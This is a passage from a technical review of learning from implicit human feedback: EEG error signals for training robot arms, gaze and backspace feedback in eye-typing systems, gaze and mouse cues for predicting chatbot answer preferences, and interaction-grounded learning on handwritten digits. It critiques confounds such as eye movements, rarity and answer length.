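The December 2025 master's thesis *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025) has the same dataset and results as the July paper, and much of the same text, so it is a second account of the same experiment, not a replication.

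In a November paper, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025) used the same 12 people's recordings in a similar task. They trained the arm for longer and used a reward of 0.5 − *p*, so that an uncertain decoder had little influence. They did not report the decoders' accuracy. The table shows how often the arm succeeded; the July figures are from the last third of training.

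| Paper | Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| July | Sparse | 0% |
| July | Sparse plus brain signals | 39% |
| July | Dense | 54% |
| November | Sparse | 22% |
| November | Sparse plus brain signals, weight 0.1 | 33% |
| November | Sparse plus brain signals, weight 0.2 | 30% |
| November | Sparse plus brain signals, weight 0.3 | 37% |
| November | Sparse plus brain signals, weight 0.4 | 26% |
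| November | Sparse plus brain signals, weight 0.5 | 14% |

The papers' results differ on how much weight the brain signals should get. Larger weights did best in the July paper, but in the November paper a weight of 0.5 did worse than using no brain signals. Kim and colleagues suggest that the decoder's noise made the arm too cautious, which fits the lower number of collisions at that weight. The November gains are uncertain because success varied widely between runs (the standard deviation at a weight of 0.3 was 45 percentage points), the paper reports no significance test, and 0.3 was the best of the five weights tried.

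### What replayed recordings can test

None of these experiments used live brain signals during learning. The July paper reports "online" accuracy, but Kim and colleagues replayed the old recordings, and the November experiments also used replayed recordings. One reason to replay recordings is to save time, since a single observer would have needed 83 hours to provide a separate two-second recording for each of the 150,000 training steps in July.

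The people in the dataset never saw the simulated arm, so their brains could not have responded to what it did. The researchers must have chosen which recording to play after each movement, but neither paper explains how. If they played an "error" recording whenever the arm did something wrong, the judgment came from a programmed rule and the brain data only added realistic noise. If they played the recordings in a fixed order whatever the arm did, the brain signals contained no information about its movements, and the improvement must have some other cause.

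On the more favourable reading, the studies show that a robot arm can learn from a decoder that is often wrong. They cannot show whether the arm's movements would contaminate the signal, because those movements could not affect the recordings. That evidence has to come from experiments in which people watched the device whose actions the decoder was evaluating.

### Eye movements

The front of the eye is electrically positive compared with the back, so turning the eyes changes the voltage at nearby electrodes. People tend to follow a moving device with their eyes. If the device's direction is related to whether its movement is correct, a classifier can detect errors from the eye signals alone.

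Iturrate and colleagues measured this in ten people. In one task, a circle in the middle of the screen jumped to one of three rectangles (up, left or right), one of which was marked as the goal. The circle went to the wrong rectangle on 20% of jumps. The goal stayed the same for 50 jumps at a time, so while the goal was on the right, every jump to the right was correct and every other jump was an error. Within those recordings, a decoder that detected only eye direction would be indistinguishable from one that detected errors.

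The researchers trained classifiers on one goal position and tested them on the same position and on the others, using both the raw signal and a filtered version. The filter used independent component analysis, which separates a recording into sources that vary independently of each other. They kept only the sources that seemed to come from brain areas involved in processing errors. Many of the discarded sources were eye movements.

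| Signal | Correct movements recognized, same goal | Errors recognized, same goal | Drop in accuracy with other goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 92% | 83% | 14–17 points |
| Filtered | 89% | 78% | About 6 points |

The raw signal gave better results on the usual test, where the training and test data come from the same situation, but worse results once the goal moved. A designer who chose a decoder by its accuracy on the usual test would have chosen the more contaminated one.

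Chavarriaga and colleagues cite several studies in which eye movements had little influence on the signals used for decoding, though they still recommend checking for it. These findings are compatible with those of Iturrate and colleagues, because the influence of eye movements depends on whether they help to predict errors in that experiment, and they help a lot when the goal is fixed.

### Implicit cursor control

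The best-known live demonstration, *Neuroadaptive technology enables implicit cursor control based on medial prefrontal cortex activity* (Zander, Krol and colleagues, 2016), addressed eye movements in both its design and its analysis. Participants watched a cursor jump between the points of a grid, in up to eight directions, with a target in one corner. During calibration, the cursor made 600 random jumps. The researchers trained a classifier for each person to distinguish jumps straight towards the target from jumps that pointed at least 135 degrees away from it.

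Then 16 people watched a cursor that learned from the classifier's labels. The cursor became more likely to move in a direction again when the classifier labelled a jump that way as correct, and less likely when it labelled the jump as incorrect. The participants did not know that they were influencing the cursor. The table shows the median number of jumps the cursor needed to reach the target. The figures for perfect feedback come from a simulation in which every jump received the right label.

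| Grid | Random cursor | Cursor trained by brain signals | Perfect feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 points | 27 | 13 | 10 |
| 6 × 6 points | 90 | 23 | 14 |

The target could be in any of the four corners, so no direction was always right. To find out what the classifier relied on, Zander and colleagues separated the recordings into sources, including eye and muscle activity, and calculated how much each contributed to the classifier's decisions. Most of the contribution came from the medial prefrontal cortex, a frontal brain region that includes areas involved in monitoring errors. The cursor also succeeded on a larger grid that was not used in training. Together, these results are good evidence that the system was not mainly relying on eye movements.

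It is less clear what the activity in that region represents. The cursor might have learned from people's preferences, or from how much each jump stood out visually, since a jump towards a marked target may attract more attention than other jumps. A later paper, *Salience versus valence in implicit cursor control*, reports first indications that separate processes in the brain handle preference and visual salience. It notes that the distinction also matters for privacy, because a system that reads people's preferences without their knowledge is more intrusive than one that detects what catches their eye.

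The participants also pressed a key after each jump to say whether it was acceptable. The key presses did not affect the cursor, but the task made people evaluate every jump. Someone who glances at a robot while doing something else may respond less strongly. Chavarriaga and colleagues report that ErrPs are smaller in people who only monitor a device than in people who control it.

### Surprise and error

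Rare events produce brain responses that resemble ErrPs, and most experiments make errors rare. A classifier trained on such data may therefore be partly detecting rarity rather than error. The simplest check is to make errors common. Ferrez and Millán ran an experiment in which half of the movements were errors, and Chavarriaga and Millán ran one with 40%. In both, the ErrPs had a similar shape but were smaller than in experiments with rarer errors. Chavarriaga and colleagues conclude that rarity affects the response but cannot fully explain it. The experiment with 50% errors is the stronger evidence, since errors and correct movements were equally common.

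The cursor study provides similar evidence. During calibration the cursor jumped in random directions, so jumps away from the target were not unusual, yet the response changed steadily with the angle between the jump and the target. However, Zander and colleagues suspect that people still expected the cursor to move toward the target. If so, the response still reflects surprise, but the surprise depends on what people expected rather than on how often each jump occurred.

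The distinction matters most when a robot starts learning. If a decoder responded only to rarity and the robot was right on 20% of its attempts, the decoder would flag the rare successes as errors and teach the robot to avoid them. If the robot started out right 80% of the time, the same decoder would flag its mistakes and help it improve, because it reinforces whatever the robot already does most. Real ErrPs depend only partly on rarity, but their size will still change as the robot improves, just as it differed between reliable and unreliable algorithms in an experiment by de Visser and colleagues. A decoder calibrated at one error rate may therefore be less accurate at another.

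### Differences between tasks

The response also depends on what the person is watching. Iturrate and colleagues gave the same ten people a second task, in which a square moved one step at a time along a line, towards or away from a goal. The response peaked at different times in the two tasks. A classifier trained on the first task recognized only 51% of the errors in the second, compared with 73% for one trained on the second task itself. A classifier trained on the second task recognized 66% of the errors in the first, compared with 78% for one trained on the first.

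Adapting the old classifier to the new task helped at first, but a classifier trained from scratch overtook it after 32 to 66 labelled movements. With the small set of features used, about five minutes of recording was enough to train a good new classifier. That is little work in a laboratory, but a home robot moves from one chore to another, and someone would have to stage labelled errors for each chore.

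To help a classifier carry over to new tasks, Omedes, Iturrate and colleagues, in *Using frequency-domain features for the generalization of EEG error-related potentials*, used the strength of slow rhythms in the signal instead of its exact shape over time, because shifts in timing between tasks affect rhythms less. In their test with six people, accuracy on a new task fell less than it did with the signal's shape. The response is more stable when the task stays the same. *Invariance and variability in interaction error-related potentials* found that it barely changed over time for the same person and interface, though it varied more between people.

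### Errors that begin in the brain

When a person controls a device with their brain, their brain activity also helps to cause the errors. *Cortical Topography of Error-Related High-Frequency Potentials During Erroneous Control* (Wilson, Sarma and colleagues, 2019) reports recordings from electrodes on the surface of the brain in three patients being monitored for epilepsy. The patients moved a cursor up by imagining a movement and down by resting. The researchers studied unstaged errors, in which the cursor moved the wrong way for at least 400 milliseconds. Activity rose after these errors in several areas. In some of them it rose only when the patient was imagining a movement, and in one part of the parietal cortex only when the patient was resting. The analysis pooled thousands of measurements from three people as if they were independent, so it is weak evidence about people in general.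 But it suggests that the brain's response to an error can depend on what the person was doing when the error occurred.

In *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity*, Gontier, Hockeimer and colleagues (2026) worked with four people with spinal cord injuries who moved a cursor using electrodes implanted in the motor cortex. They trained a classifier to detect when the cursor was moving away from its target. During live use, the system cut the cursor's speed to 30% whenever it detected an error, which improved control.

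Activity in the motor cortex changed at least 80 milliseconds before the cursor started to move away, so this early signal cannot be a response to seeing the cursor move away. The person may already have seen it veering off course, or the signal may be part of the faulty brain activity that sent the cursor the wrong way. Either signal is useful for slowing a cursor down, but a robot could learn whether its own choices were good only from the person's evaluation.

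On many days the cursor tended to drift the same way, so Gontier and colleagues also tested whether their classifier was recognizing a direction rather than an error. The classifier detected errors and ignored correct movements in every direction, worked for target positions left out of its training, and was no more accurate on days when the drift was stronger. These checks are more thorough than most in this literature and require no extra equipment or participants.

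### Countermeasures and their limits

Researchers usually deal with an unobserved reward by starting with a calibration period in which the reward is known. They stage errors, so they know which movements were wrong and can train a decoder directly, without sign ambiguity. (A later section describes attempts to learn without this labelled calibration.) But staging works only if the experimenter knows what the person wants. A cursor moving away from a marked target is easy to stage, but an arm passing slightly too close to a bottle is much harder, because people differ in how close is too close. The 2025 studies hoped to learn this kind of preference.

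Researchers can also balance the movements, so that each one is right as often as any other. In Iturrate and colleagues' first task, combining the recordings from all three goals does this if the wrong jumps are spread evenly. Eye direction alone then no longer predicts an error, but other features of eye movements still might. For example, if people keep looking at the goal, their eyes may move only when the circle jumps somewhere else, whatever the direction. Learning also upsets the balance, because a robot that improves makes the right movement far more often than the wrong ones.

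Filters that remove eye activity let people look where they like, which matters for everyday use. *Feel Your Reach*, a review of a project on controlling a robotic arm, calls this a crucial step because restricting eye movements makes control feel unnatural. However, these filters do not remove the brain's responses to seeing a movement or to surprise, and some of that activity comes from the same areas as the ErrP.

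Regression can in principle remove any influence that the designer has recorded. Suppose the voltage *y* at some moment follows

*y* = *b* × *a* + *c* × *e* + noise

where *a* is 1 if the robot moved right and 0 if it moved left, and *e* is 1 if the movement was an error. Let *b* be 3 microvolts and *c* be 4, and let 20% of the movements to the right and 60% of those to the left be errors. The average voltage is then 3 + 0.2 × 4 = 3.8 after movements to the right and 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 after movements to the left. A regression on direction alone estimates its effect as 3.8 − 2.4 = 1.4 microvolts. As with answer length, subtracting this also removes the difference in reward.

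If the errors are labelled, the regression can include both *a* and *e*, and it recovers the true value of 3. Subtracting 3 microvolts after each movement to the right leaves averages of 0.8 and 2.4, which are proportional to the true error rates. The designer can then apply the same correction to new, unlabelled recordings.

This fails if the direction completely determines whether a movement is an error, as in a block with a fixed goal and only two directions, because *b* and *c* cannot then be estimated separately. It also fails if the response to an error depends on the movement, as Wilson and colleagues' results suggest it might. The equation then needs an extra term for each combination of movement and error, and estimating these terms takes labelled errors for every movement. The effects of unrecorded events, such as a glance at the clock, remain in the signal.

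The 2025 robot papers report none of these checks. Their 1 to 20 hertz filter does not remove eye movements, which are mostly slow. Iturrate and colleagues used a narrower range, 0.5 to 10 hertz, and still found that eye movements were the best predictor of errors for one goal position. The July paper lists a test with live EEG and a real robot as future work. In such a test, the arm's movements would affect the recordings for the first time, and would affect them more as the arm learned.

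## Gaze as feedback in eye typing and chatbot reading

Eye movements were mostly a hindrance in the robot experiments, but people who type with their eyes use them as input. Researchers have also tried to infer from gaze which of a chatbot's answers a reader prefers. In both cases, the eyes respond to what the system has just put on the screen.

### How a tracker finds where someone is looking

An eye tracker films the eyes and estimates from each image where on the screen the person is looking. It usually learns to do this during calibration, when the person looks at a series of dots at known positions. *WebGazer* (Papoutsaki, Daskalova and colleagues, 2016) describes a free tracker that uses an ordinary webcam. One version shrinks the image of each eye to 6 by 10 pixels, which gives 120 brightness values for the two eyes. One weighted sum of these values estimates the horizontal position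 of the gaze, and another estimates the vertical position. Regression finds the weights that best fit examples where the gaze position is known.

Calibration becomes less accurate when the person moves or the light changes. People who work with patients who have ALS, a motor neurone disease, told Saran, Alber and colleagues (*EyeO*, 2023) that patients often recalibrate as many as 50 times a day.

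WebGazer avoids these interruptions by recalibrating during normal use. It treats the cursor position at each click as the exact point of gaze, although an earlier study had found an average distance of 74 pixels between the two. In an online test, gaze estimates from the two better versions missed the clicked point by 175 and 210 pixels, which is several lines of ordinary web text.

### Correcting a tracker that people are correcting

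Most eye-typing systems show people the tracker's estimate of where they are looking. Suppose this estimate appears as a dot that is 75 pixels too far to the right. Someone who wants to type H sees the dot land to the right of the key, so they look 75 pixels to the left of the key to move the dot onto it. The log then shows a dot on the H and a correctly typed H, with no sign that the calibration is wrong.

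Let *g* be the point the person is really looking at, *m* the tracker's error and *c* the correction that the system currently applies. The dot appears at

*g* + *m* + *c*

While typing, the person moves their eyes until the dot is on the key. The distance between the dot and the key is then zero whatever the value of *c*, so it cannot show whether the correction is right.

Saran and colleagues' keyboard, EyeO, learns only when the person is reading. People look up at the text box to check what they have typed, and they have no reason to steer the dot there. If they look at the last letter, the tracker's uncorrected estimate is the letter's position plus the error to correct, *m*. EyeO finds *m* by subtracting the letter's known position from the estimate. It uses only steady gazes within 150 pixels of the last letter and averages up to 64 recent readings.

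In the experiment, 19 people typed five phrases with EyeO and five with a keyboard that kept its initial calibration. For four of each five phrases, the researchers shifted the gaze estimates by 75 pixels. People typed 22.7 characters a minute with EyeO and 20.3 without it, and 14 of them preferred EyeO while three preferred the other keyboard. Because the other keyboard made no corrections, the study shows that correcting the tracker helps, but not that reading gives better corrections than typing. EyeO also learns only when people read the text they have typed, so it had nothing to learn from one participant who watched the keys turn red instead.

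Other systems learn the intended target from the user's hand. Liu, Liang and Shi (2025) place a cursor at the estimated gaze point, and the user corrects its position by sliding a thumb before it clicks. *GazeSwipe* (2025) describes a touchscreen interface that recalibrates from similar thumb movements without the user noticing. The cursor's final position shows what the person wanted, even if their eyes followed the cursor. The system should compare that position with the gaze estimate from before the cursor appeared.

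These methods need an event, such as a tap, that reveals the target. *SurgGaze* (2026) raises the question of what could replace the tap during keyhole surgery. Without such an event, existing methods mostly assume that people look at whatever stands out most in the scene, as *GazeAgent* (2026) points out.

### Learning from backspaces

Gao, Reddy and colleagues (2022) went further in *X2T* and trained the choice of word itself. Their system takes photographs of the user's eyes (the context *x*) and shows a word it has picked (the action *a*), which the user can delete with a backspace (the feedback). The system treats a deleted word as a reward of 0 and any other word as a reward of 1.

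A neural network learns to predict this reward from the photographs and the word. X2T combines its prediction with the probabilities from an existing gaze-typing system, the default interface:

score(*a*) = P(user keeps *a*, given *x*) × P(default interface picks *a*, given *x*)

Suppose the default interface gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, but the network predicts that the user would keep "cat" 30% of the time and "dog" 60%. The scores are 0.15 and 0.24, so X2T types "dog". After each word, it adjusts the network slightly so that its predictions better fit the record of kept and deleted words.

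Twelve people typed assigned sentences by using webcam eye tracking to choose among eight words on a screen. Each person first made 250 selections with the default interface to provide initial training data, then 250 more with the default interface and 250 with X2T. Half the people used X2T first in this second stage. The two systems were equally accurate at first. The default interface then got worse, possibly because people moved and the lighting changed, while X2T stayed about as accurate. X2T did better for 10 of the 12 people.

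X2T uses separate channels to distinguish a user's reaction to the display from dissatisfaction. It takes the photographs before it shows the word, so they cannot contain a reaction to that word. The user then judges the word with a button that works independently of the eye tracker. Requiring this separate signal makes the feedback less implicit, since a backspace is a deliberate correction, and excludes people who cannot press a button or give some other yes-or-no signal.

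The participants deleted wrong words and kept correct ones in 98.6% of cases. But they had been told what to type, and someone texting a friend might not bother to correct "a" to "the". If people leave some mistakes uncorrected more often than others, X2T will learn to favour those mistakes. Gao and colleagues flipped rewards at random to test the effect of errors in the feedback, and X2T did worse than the default interface only when half of the rewards were wrong. Random flips affect every word equally, so this does not test selective correction.

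People also seem to have changed how they used their eyes. When the researchers trained and tested X2T on photographs from the sessions with the default interface, it did worse than it had in its own sessions. The default interface also did worse than X2T on the photographs from X2T's sessions, and the researchers concluded that people had adapted to X2T specifically. The second result is weaker evidence, because X2T might do better on most photographs anyway. If people did adapt, X2T's choices changed its later contexts as well as its feedback, which the formal work on interaction-grounded learning (IGL) usually rules out.

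### Detecting typing errors from the eyes and the brain

A keyboard could also detect errors without a button. *An error-aware gaze-based keyboard by means of a hybrid BCI system* (Kalaganis, Chatzilari and colleagues, 2018) combined eye movements with ErrPs, the brain's responses to noticed errors. Ten people memorized sentences and typed them by looking at each letter for half a second. The researchers told them to leave any wrong letter in place and try again, and could therefore label every letter as right or wrong.

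Gaze keyboards normally show continuously which key the person is looking at, so people may notice an error at any moment. Kalaganis and colleagues turned this display off and showed only the typed letter. Correct and wrong letters then appeared in the same way and at a known time, so the classifier could not distinguish them by their appearance on the screen alone. People usually looked away towards the next letter after a correct one, but moved their eyes only slightly after a wrong one, because the letter they wanted was usually close by.

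The researchers trained one classifier on the brain recordings and another on the eye movements. For each letter, they used whichever classifier was more confident.

| Signal | Errors detected | Correct letters recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Brain | 73% | 84% |
| Gaze | 90% | 71% |
| Both | 86% | 83% |

About 10% of the letters were wrong, so in 1,000 letters the combined classifier would delete 86 of the 100 errors but also about 154 of the 900 correct letters. Kalaganis and colleagues therefore made the classifier more cautious. It then recognized 98.4% of correct letters and detected 41.8% of errors, so it would delete about 42 errors and 14 correct letters.

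They also checked whether voltages from the eyes had contaminated the brain signal. Eye movements in opposite directions produce opposite voltages, so they grouped one participant's recordings by the direction of the eye movement after a correct letter. The signal at the top of the head did not reverse with direction, but it seemed to vary with the speed of the eyes. The classifier may therefore detect brain activity that accompanies looking for the next letter, as well as the response to an error.

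That is still useful for typing, because people move on only when the letter is right. But it depends on the keyboard layout. In the word "was", each letter is close to the next, so the eye movement after a correct letter looks more like the one after an error. A classifier that relies on people moving on would also be little use in a task where they keep looking at the same place whether or not the system made an error.

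The keyboard never deleted letters during the experiment. In a simulation based on the recordings, automatic deletion cut the average time per sentence from 29.4 to 26.7 seconds, or about 9%, although three of the ten people would have taken longer. In live use, people would also see the keyboard delete correct letters, and the classifier would have to handle their reactions.

### Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer

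Someone reading a chatbot's answer isn't trying to select a key, and there is no obvious moment when an error appears, so Chang and colleagues also asked the 59 crowdworkers in their gaze and mouse study which answers they preferred. Their dataset, IFLLM, contains 1,336 questions. The crowdworkers chose topics from Wikipedia and asked chatbots at least three questions about each. For 695 of the questions, they saw two answers side by side and said which they preferred. For the rest, they saw one answer at a time, rated it and compared it with the previous one. A webcam tracker and the browser recorded gaze and mouse positions about ten times a second.

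Chang and colleagues computed features such as the length of each answer, how long the person looked at it, the last character they reached, and the differences between the two answers. They computed almost all the same features for the mouse. They then used a random forest, which combines the predictions of many small decision trees, to predict which answer the person preferred.

They used these predictions to train eight small language models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, by direct preference optimization, which makes a model more likely to produce preferred answers and less likely to produce rejected ones. GPT-4.1-mini scored each model's answers from 1 to 10 before and after training. The table shows results for the side-by-side questions. "Selected" means the 50 features that mattered most in a first forest.

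| Information used to predict preferences | Accuracy | Average gain in answer score |
|---|---|---|
| Text only (a language model, ModernBERT) | 55.5% | 0.12 |
| All features | 60.7% | – |
| Selected features, without mouse | 60.9% | 0.11 |
| Selected features, without gaze | 62.7% | 0.35 |
| Selected features, gaze and mouse | 64.2% | 0.19 |

The paper's headline result is a rise in accuracy from 55% to 64%, but the 64% is probably too high because Chang and colleagues selected the 50 features using all the data, including the pairs on which they later tested the forest. The forest that used every feature avoided this problem and reached 60.7%, which is still about five percentage points better than text alone. With 695 pairs, though, each accuracy is uncertain by about two points.

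Mouse features without gaze gave the best training result, nearly tripling the gain from text alone. Adding gaze reduced the gain to 0.19, which is hard to distinguish from the gain with text alone, given standard errors of about 0.05. Training directly on the crowdworkers' stated preferences gave a gain of only 0.11, but that comparison is not quite fair, because the other models learned more from high-confidence predictions and the stated preferences had no confidence scores.

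One round of training on the mouse features also did not produce longer answers. Their average length was 228.6 before training, 202.5 after training on the mouse features, and 208.8 after training on stated preferences instead. The researchers did not record how people read the new answers, so they could not check whether the forest would still judge them correctly.

Most chat assistants show one answer at a time, which makes the task harder. When Chang and colleagues tried to predict people's ratings of single answers from 1 to 5, the forest explained only about 5% of the variation. They suggest that people use the scale differently and rarely change their rating within a session.

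The mouse and gaze signals may also be less independent than they seem. IFLLM uses WebGazer, whose 2016 version recalibrated itself by assuming that people look at the cursor. If IFLLM's version did this while people were reading, it would have pulled the gaze estimates towards the mouse. It may not have done so, since Brown University, which hosts the software, notes that the current version no longer matches the one in the WebGazer paper.

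### Gaze that no reader produced

Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024) reported larger gains in *Seeing Eye to AI* with a method called GazeReward. They used existing models to predict how long an average reader would look at each word, and recorded no gaze data themselves. These models were based on gaze data that other researchers had recorded while people read texts unrelated to the chatbot answers. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues added the predicted reading times to the input of a reward model, a language model trained to score answers according to human preferences.

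The table shows how often the reward models chose the answer that people preferred in two public datasets. The last column gives the best result from the three to six variants tried for each model.

| Dataset | Reward model | Text only | With predicted gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST1 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 65.9% | 70.2% |
| OASST1 | Llama 3 8B | 65.5% | 71.5% |
| OASST1 | Mistral 7B | 66.3% | 71.0% |
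| HelpSteer2 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 54.7% | 62.3% |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 62.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Mistral 7B | 54.1% | 58.7% |

These gains cannot come from readers' reactions, because the predicted gaze is computed from the question and the answer alone and contains no information that the text does not. Xie and colleagues proved that the reward cannot be learned from feedback alone in this case. GazeReward can learn it because it also trains on human preference labels. The predicted reading times may simply present useful facts about the text, such as which words are hard, in a convenient form.

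The extra network that processes the reading times might also help by itself. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues compared their models only with versions that had no added features. A better test would give the same network each word's length and rarity, or randomly shuffled reading times. If the models did equally well with these inputs, the gain would have little to do with gaze.

*OASST-ETC Dataset* recorded the eye movements of 24 people as they read and judged pairs of answers to 360 prompts from OASST1. A similar test could add this real gaze to a model that already has the predicted gaze and measure how much the accuracy improves.

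### Separating satisfaction from length, layout and difficulty

Neither IFLLM nor GazeReward separates satisfaction from these other influences. IFLLM comes closer because its forest is trained on stated preferences and takes each answer's length as an input, so it could learn that a long look at a long answer means little. The preference labels also resolve the sign ambiguity by showing whether a long look usually means approval.

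However, Chang and colleagues did not train a forest on answer length alone, so it is unclear how much gaze and mouse movements add beyond length. They note that length was much less important in their forest than gaze and mouse features. But one of the most useful features, the last character a person reached, depends partly on length because it can't exceed the length of the answer, so the forest could have been using length indirectly.

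Layout affects the mouse features directly. Long answers did not fit in their boxes, so people had to move the mouse there to scroll, which Chang and colleagues suggest partly explains why the mouse features were useful. With a taller box, the same satisfied reader might not move the mouse. The study randomly varied which chatbot's answer appeared on each side and whether a chatbot used bullet points, but not the size of the boxes. It also did not measure how hard an answer was to read, so the forest might misclassify confusion as interest.

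As a first check, researchers could use the existing data to train the forest on length, side, format and word difficulty, then add gaze and mouse movements and see how much its predictions improve, especially for pairs of similar length.

A stronger control would show the same two answers to many people, in random positions, and ask which they prefer. Suppose people who prefer answer A look at it for, say, 20 seconds on average, and people who prefer answer B look at A for 17. Both groups read the same words, so the length of A cannot explain the difference. The researchers could then swap the gaze recordings among people who saw the same pair in the same layout. Any accuracy that remained would come from the answers and the layout rather than the individual reader's reaction. IFLLM does not allow this test because its participants asked their own questions.

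Some readers would still find A harder than others would, so the researchers would also need to ask about difficulty or test comprehension. They could measure the effect of layout separately by randomly varying the font and box height, much as search engines swap results.

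## Guessing digits from picture feedback

The brain and gaze decoders described so far learned from labels, such as staged errors, assigned sentences or stated preferences. In 2021, Xie and colleagues proposed a way to learn without labels. They intended it for devices such as a prosthetic arm that adapts to its user's control signals, but tested it on a much simpler task with handwritten digits.

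In each round, the system sees a picture of a handwritten digit (the context *x*) and guesses which of the ten digits it is (the action *a*). The latent reward *r* is 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the system receives a picture of that number, also handwritten, as feedback (*y*). The system isn't told what these feedback pictures mean. All the pictures come from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. The handwriting varies from round to round, so the decoder also has to learn that differently drawn 1s mean the same thing.

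Ones and zeros make the task easy for people to follow but don't help the algorithm. It would work just as well with pictures of cats for right guesses and dogs for wrong ones, provided the decoder could learn to tell them apart.

### Feedback that depends only on the reward

The method relies on the 2021 condition that, given the reward, the feedback is independent of the context and the action. The digit task satisfies this exactly, because the computer picks a random picture of a one after any correct guess and a random picture of a zero after any wrong guess. For example, a slanted one is as likely after a correct guess of 3 as after a correct guess of 7.

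The independence assumption lets a single decoder serve every context and action. It also rules out most of the signals in earlier sections, where the feedback changed with the length of an answer or the direction of a movement. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the early independence assumptions are often too restrictive in practice, since users may react differently to the same outcome. Regressing out known events has drawbacks, but it can sometimes bring the feedback closer to meeting the assumption.

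### Scoring a policy and a decoder together

Let *q*₁ be the decoder's average output after a right guess and *q*₀ its average output after a wrong one. Under the assumption, these averages are the same whatever the digit and whatever the guess. If a policy is right in a share *v* of rounds, its average decoded reward is

*v* × *q*₁ + (1 − *v*) × *q*₀ = *q*₀ + *v* × (*q*₁ − *q*₀)

The formula for the robot with an imperfect error decoder had the same form, but here the algorithm also has to find the decoder. It cannot simply maximize the decoded reward, because a decoder that always outputs 1 gives every policy a perfect score.

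Xie and colleagues therefore subtract the decoded reward of a baseline policy that guesses at random. If random guesses are right in a share *v*₀ of rounds, *q*₀ cancels and the difference is

(*v* − *v*₀) × (*q*₁ − *q*₀)

The left factor measures how much better the policy really is than random guessing, and the right factor measures the decoder's quality, from 1 for perfect to −1 for fully inverted. A decoder that always gives the same output has a quality of zero, so it now scores zero.

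Suppose a policy is right 82% of the time, and the decoder outputs 1 after 95% of right guesses and 5% of wrong ones. The policy's decoded reward is 0.82 × 0.95 + 0.18 × 0.05 = 0.788. Random guessing gets 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.14. The difference is 0.648, which equals (0.82 − 0.1) × (0.95 − 0.05), or 0.72 × 0.9. The algorithm can calculate 0.648 from the feedback alone, without access to either factor.

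The product of two negative factors is also positive, so a policy that is worse than random can score well with an inverted decoder. The table shows the scores for the extreme cases.

| Policy | Decoder | Score with ten digits | Score with two actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | Correct | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Always wrong | Inverted | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Always right | Inverted | −0.9 | −0.5 |
| Always wrong | Correct | −0.1 | −0.5 |

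With ten digits, the correct solution scores far higher than the inverted one, because random guessing is right only 10% of the time and accuracy can rise much further from there than it can fall. With two actions, one of which is right, random guessing is right half the time, so the two solutions tie and the method fails no matter how much data it has. If random choices satisfied people 60% of the time, the inverted solution would score 0.6 and the correct one 0.4.

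The assumption that the baseline is usually wrong is safe when the task is to guess one of ten digits, but not when a chat assistant chooses between two reasonable answers.

### Learning from random guesses

The algorithm starts by guessing at random for *N* rounds and recording each context, action and feedback picture. These records are enough to estimate the score of any other policy. In about one round in ten, the random guess matches the other policy's guess, and the feedback from those rounds shows how that policy would have done. The estimate is the average of the decoder's output over all rounds, after multiplying it by 9 in matching rounds and by −1 in all others.

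The algorithm then looks for the policy and decoder that together make this average as large as possible. A policy only slightly better than chance is enough for both to start improving. Suppose the initial policy is right 20% of the time. When the feedback was a one, the random guess was correct, so the policy matches it 20% of the time and the average weight is 0.2 × 9 − 0.8 = 1. When the feedback was a zero, the policy matches the guess about 8.9% of the time, and the average weight is about −0.11. The decoder can therefore raise the overall average by outputting 1 for ones and 0 for zeros. Once it does, the policy can raise the average further by favouring guesses that led to ones.

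But if the initial policy happens to be right only 5% of the time, the average weight is −0.5 for ones and about 0.06 for zeros, so the decoder learns to treat zeros as success. The policy then learns to avoid the correct digit. Training ends at the inverted solution, which scores 0.1, and no small change to the policy or the decoder raises that score.

The baseline check for sign ambiguity detects an inverted decoder, because such a decoder labels 90% of the random guesses as successes. After flipping the decoder, the designer has to train the policy again. Running the training several times from different starting points and keeping the run with the highest score would also help.

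After training, the system uses the learned policy for all the remaining rounds. Xie and colleagues proved that the total regret of this explore-then-exploit approach over *T* rounds grows roughly in proportion to *T* to the power 2/3. The exponent comes from balancing two losses. The system loses at most *N* in reward during the *N* random rounds. The learned policy's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, so the system loses about *T*/√*N* over the remaining rounds. The two losses are equal when *N* is about *T* to the power 2/3. Ignoring constants, a system that runs for a million rounds should explore for about 10,000 of them, and it loses about 1% of the reward it could have had.

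The constants depend heavily on the decoder. The score is the policy's advantage times the decoder's quality, so when that quality is low, a small error in the score can correspond to a large error in the policy. If the best available decoder has a quality of 0.1, an error of 0.01 in the score can correspond to a loss of 10 percentage points in accuracy. The proof therefore requires feedback that differs clearly between right and wrong guesses, as well as the independence assumption.

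### Accuracy on clean feedback

Xie and colleagues compared their algorithm with two others that had more information.

| What the algorithm saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The correct digit in every round (supervised learning) | 90.6% |
| Whether its guess was right (contextual bandit) | 85.6% |
| Only the feedback picture (IGL) | 82.2% |

Hiding the reward lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, less than the 5 points lost when the system learned only whether a single guess was right. Ordinary neural networks exceed 99% on MNIST with supervised learning, so these figures are useful only for comparison with each other.

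The experiment is good evidence that the method works when its assumptions hold. It cannot show how often real feedback satisfies those assumptions, because the researchers designed the experiment's feedback to satisfy them.

### Clustering the feedback cannot replace the objective

The feedback in this task falls into two obvious groups, so a simpler method could sort the pictures into two clusters and call the rarer one success, since random guesses are usually wrong. Xie and colleagues proved in 2021 that such clustering does not work in general, because feedback can form groups for reasons unrelated to the reward.

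Suppose the pictures differ in stroke thickness as well as in the digit they show. Two versions of the task both use random guessing.

- **The digit carries the reward:** the picture is a one after a right guess and a zero after a wrong guess. Regardless of the guess, 10% of pictures have thick strokes.
- **The thickness carries the reward:** the strokes are thick after a right guess and thin after a wrong guess. Regardless of the guess, 10% of pictures are ones.

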